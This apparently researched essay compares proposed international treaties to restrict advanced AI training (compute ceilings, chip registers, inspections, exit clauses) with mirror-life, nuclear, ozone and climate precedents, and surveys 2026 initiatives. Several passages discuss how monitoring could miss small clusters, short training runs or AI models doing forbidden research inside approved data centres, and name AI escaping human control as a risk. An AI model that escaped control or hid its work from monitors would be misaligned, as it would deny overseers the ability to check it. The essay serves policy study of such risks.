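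Clause 3 caps the length of mirror DNA at 10,000 units, and a cap might work here. Chemists can already make mirror DNA thousands of units long, so the limit would still allow much of today's research. The smallest genome on which a bacterium has grown in a laboratory has about 530,000 pairs of units, or 53 times the limit. Someone trying to join that many pieces would need a lot of material and time, which would give suppliers, inspectors and colleagues more chances to notice.

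The nine countries in clause 9 could be those where the 38 scientists worked: Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Requiring any six of them would avoid the CTBT's mistake of giving each named state a veto. The treaty could then take effect without the United States or China. But it would protect the world much less if either stayed out for long, so the members would need some way to get them to join.

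The two years' notice in clause 11 gives other countries plenty of warning while a mirror bacterium is a decade away. But if the earlier clauses allow laboratories to develop the ribosome and the long DNA in the meantime, the remaining work might take only months, and a country could give notice, wait out the two years and finish soon afterwards.

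## What would carry over to the development of advanced AI

Companies already sell advanced AI and compete to improve it, whereas nobody makes money from mirror bacteria. A government that restricted AI development would give up far more than one that restricted work on mirror bacteria, and would want to be much surer that its rivals were doing the same. Perhaps for that reason, people who draft AI treaties have borrowed more from arms control than from bioethics or climate policy.

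### Three proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which would let companies build larger models as long as public auditors were satisfied. Finke mainly considers how a limit on AI should end.

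| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Developing superintelligence, or training any model above a ceiling | Training above a threshold without audits, or after auditors find an unacceptable risk | Training above a ceiling |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ operations, with approval needed above 10²² | For AI safety institutes to set | No figure, but a ceiling of the same type |
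| Who checks | A technical body under an American-Chinese council | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors | Left open |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes | Governments pause the work | Mainly damage to the violator's reputation |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters | Not specified | 4 months' notice, and expiry after five years unless extended |
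| Main precedents | Nuclear and chemical arms control | Nuclear safety audits, chemical weapons inspections | The ozone convention, nuclear treaties |

### A ceiling on training

Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can measure. The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or further training a model that predates the treaty with more than 10²³. Below those limits, developers would need approval only for training that used more than 10²² operations. The treaty would count unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, and so avoid the Oviedo Convention's difficulty with the word "aim".

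The ceiling is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since anyone can already download many of them. The European Union's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" category only above 10²⁵ operations, and it regulates the developer without forbidding the training.

Suppose a company wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ operations. Its government would first give the technical body all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would each have to approve the work in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

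Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Occasional visits would not catch a run that short, so the draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites.

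The draft names a precedent for nearly every article:

- The ceiling follows the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.
- The register of chips follows the lists of warships in the Washington Naval Treaty and the exchange of missile locations under the 1991 START treaty.
- The monitoring of chip factories follows a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years.
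- The inspections of suspected sites follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- A rule against interfering with other countries' satellites and sensors appears in several arms treaties, including the CTBT.

Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a rule, and that the rule may still fail with AI.

### Who decides, and who could be bombed

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Together they could amend the treaty for every other party, which goes much further than the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds votes. Inspecting a suspected site would also need the Council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspection article, makes inspections much harder to block. The two powers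 would be expected to rely partly on their own intelligence services, which is realistic but leaves other members with little protection against either of them.

The response to violations is the harshest of any treaty discussed so far. After sanctions and other pressure, a member could sabotage or seize another country's chips, or destroy them in a military strike, even if that country never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that an open threat deters better than a vague one and lets the treaty set limits, such as a ban on annexing territory and a duty to state publicly when the action will stop.

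A treaty cannot remove a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on a right to strike pre-emptively, which many lawyers reject. The threat of a strike might frighten a small country with a secret data centre, but nobody is likely to bomb one in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

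### Audits instead of a ban

Earlier proposals for an international computing threshold ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold. Above it, institute staff would periodically examine a model's inner workings during its development. If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to stop the work. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management.

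This resembles the ethics review in the Oviedo Convention's research protocol, except that the reviewers would assess danger to everyone. But their tools are weaker. Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model with it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests more convincing experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners could make a bioweapon with the model's help.

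Other researchers would make the developer prove that a model is safe, as regulators do with nuclear reactors. American regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a new reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they know how a reactor's parts fail. AI developers cannot yet explain how their models produce their outputs, so a similar estimate for AI would be mostly guesswork.

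The treaty would also depend on governments to stop their own companies. An institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country, in which case the other members would have to trust its results. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a penalty for a government that ignores a bad audit.

### When the limits would end

Finke surveyed the exit rules of earlier treaties and found none that specified what had to be achieved for the restrictions to end. This omission matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because governments expect large economic benefits from AI and will want to know when they can have them.

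Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions under which the ceiling could safely be relaxed. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption such as mass unemployment. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed governments to research before the Montreal Protocol set any limits. Finke would impose the limits first because AI develops quickly.

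If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A government that wanted it to end might only have to withhold its agreement. Kyoto's targets lapsed in much the same way, when the parties never agreed on a third round. The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date, and either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them, perhaps for decades.

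Companies would also have a strong financial interest in meeting only the literal wording of any condition. Finke notes that an absence of accidents is an especially poor test, because someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

The notice periods differ because they guard against different dangers. Finke chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre faster than that, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider building one. Scher and colleagues worry more about the country that leaves, which would have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over during its twelve months' notice. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do that.

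### Why the ceiling would have to fall

A computing ceiling looks like a Kyoto target, since both are quantities. But a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it, whereas better methods let developers get more ability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a model trained at the ceiling could do what would have taken

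10²⁴ × 3ᵗ operations

when the treaty began. The table shows the effect of leaving the ceiling alone, and how far it would have to fall to keep ability constant.

| Years after the start | What a model at the old ceiling could match | Ceiling needed to hold ability constant | Chips as useful as 16 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
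| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

By the end of Finke's five years, the ban would have to start below the level at which the 2025 draft begins monitoring. After three years, a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unsupervised, and ordinary home computers might later be too.

The factor of three is an average from a 2024 study, and progress can be much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. If the yearly factor were ten, the ceiling would have to fall a hundredfold in two years instead of just over four. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. If restrictions cut the yearly factor to 1.5, the ceiling would need to fall only about eightfold in five years.

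The rules would also have to change quickly. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force. If progress were threefold each year, a ceiling would be about 6,500 times too high after that long. Under the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. Governments might find that hard to accept, but a slower procedure would be unlikely to work.

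Kyoto's trading rules would be harmful if applied to AI. Countries could buy one another's spare emissions allowances because only total emissions mattered. If AI developers could pool their training allowances, they could train one very large model, which the limit is meant to prevent. The limit has to apply to each model, as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit applied to each explosion, and a developer who exceeds it cannot make up for it by training less the next year.

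### What inspectors could count

Data centres with 100,000 H100 chips use so much power and land that they are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with about 10,000, are unsure whether they could find those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is developing its own supply chain, so tracking may become harder.

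Counting chips shows what a country could train, but the same chips can also run existing models for customers, which the draft allows, so inspectors would need to tell the two uses apart. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running models does, so limiting chips to slow cables could prevent it. Chips that securely report their own use would be less intrusive, but may take two to five years to develop. The CTBT's instruments detect nuclear explosions directly, whereas AI inspectors would have to infer forbidden training from equipment and records, more as chemical weapons inspectors do.

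Research ideas are much harder to monitor than data centres. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method and email it abroad. The draft would forbid conducting, teaching or publishing research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow, but about 70,000 people attend the field's main conferences.

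Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend it as necessary. The history of secrecy is discouraging. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work appears in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the wartime atomic bomb project. He expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate even under equally tight security.

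Progress in AI has opened another gap. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, so their draft allows those models to keep running. Leading laboratories now use AI for a growing share of their research. A lawful model in an approved data centre might therefore do forbidden research, and interviews with scientists might not reveal it. The draft's commentary acknowledges that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing.

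### Reaching companies through governments

Governments carried out nuclear tests themselves, but most leading AI developers are companies. A treaty would have to bind them through national law, as the Oviedo Convention does with clinics. The 2025 draft requires each government to have an agency that can punish forbidden research. If a company in one country employs an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, the draft makes all three governments responsible.

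Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses, much as DNA suppliers check their buyers. A regulator could then learn of a large order before the training is finished. This check would not cover developers that own their data centres.

Commercial secrets are probably the largest practical obstacle. Training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable possessions, and under the 2025 draft, inspectors from a rival country would see them. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember useful ideas. Similar fears about much milder inspections contributed to the failure of the germ-weapons protocol in 2001.

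Trade rules might persuade reluctant countries to join. Under the 2025 draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, much as the ozone treaty restricts trade. Scholefield and colleagues also favour trade incentives, citing the 2022 finding that trade and finance treaties work better than others. That finding is weak support, and the ozone treaty is better evidence, because a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty that uses trade as a threat.

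### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is one kind of device, and that software can be copied, unlike a physical material such as uranium. They also say that companies lead in AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the world was convinced of the bomb's danger after Hiroshima. Critics also argue that AI changes faster than international organisations usually can. Many conclude that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would suit AI poorly.

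Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the things compared differ. Nuclear history supplies ideas about deterrence, shows that governments once discussed very ambitious forms of control, and offers warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to a training ceiling on similar grounds, since Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The veto China would have under the 2025 draft might partly answer that objection.

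This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it concedes much of the critics' case against copying nuclear institutions. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in the review, answers the critics more directly, arguing that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. That is plausible for large-scale training, but inspecting chips does little to control research ideas or finished models, which anyone who obtains the files can copy.

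The politics may be harder than the technology. Another study in the review argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On that view, an AI treaty will not be possible until the United States and China both see an advantage in restraint. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

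### What exists now

| Step | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, its parties, once in force | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | Talks, with no fixed penalty |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Company staff, boards and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No penalty |
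| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not yet decided | Independent checkers, not yet chosen | Not yet decided |
| UN Secretary-General's call (November 2026) | No | Independent overseers, if governments agree | Not yet decided |

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Oviedo Convention, adopted its AI convention in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and others use AI. It exempts national security and, largely, research on systems not yet available for use. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model without breaching the AI convention. The Oviedo Convention, by contrast, applies to research before any treatment reaches a patient.

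The White House accord is an agreement between the American government and six companies, so it isn't a treaty. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which adds that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is slightly unfair, since outside audits go beyond self-policing. But the companies choose their auditors, and they can drop their promises, as the United States can drop its pledge not to test nuclear weapons.

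Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

The Manchester Compact is still a plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach an agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked on 23 November for a global framework within a year. By comparison, the Kyoto Protocol took two and a half years to negotiate and another seven to enter into force.

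None of these steps bans a line of research as the Oviedo Convention does, sets limits as the Kyoto Protocol does, or creates a monitoring network like the CTBT's. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding binding limits as political support grows. The Paris Call's incident alerts would fit that first stage, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.
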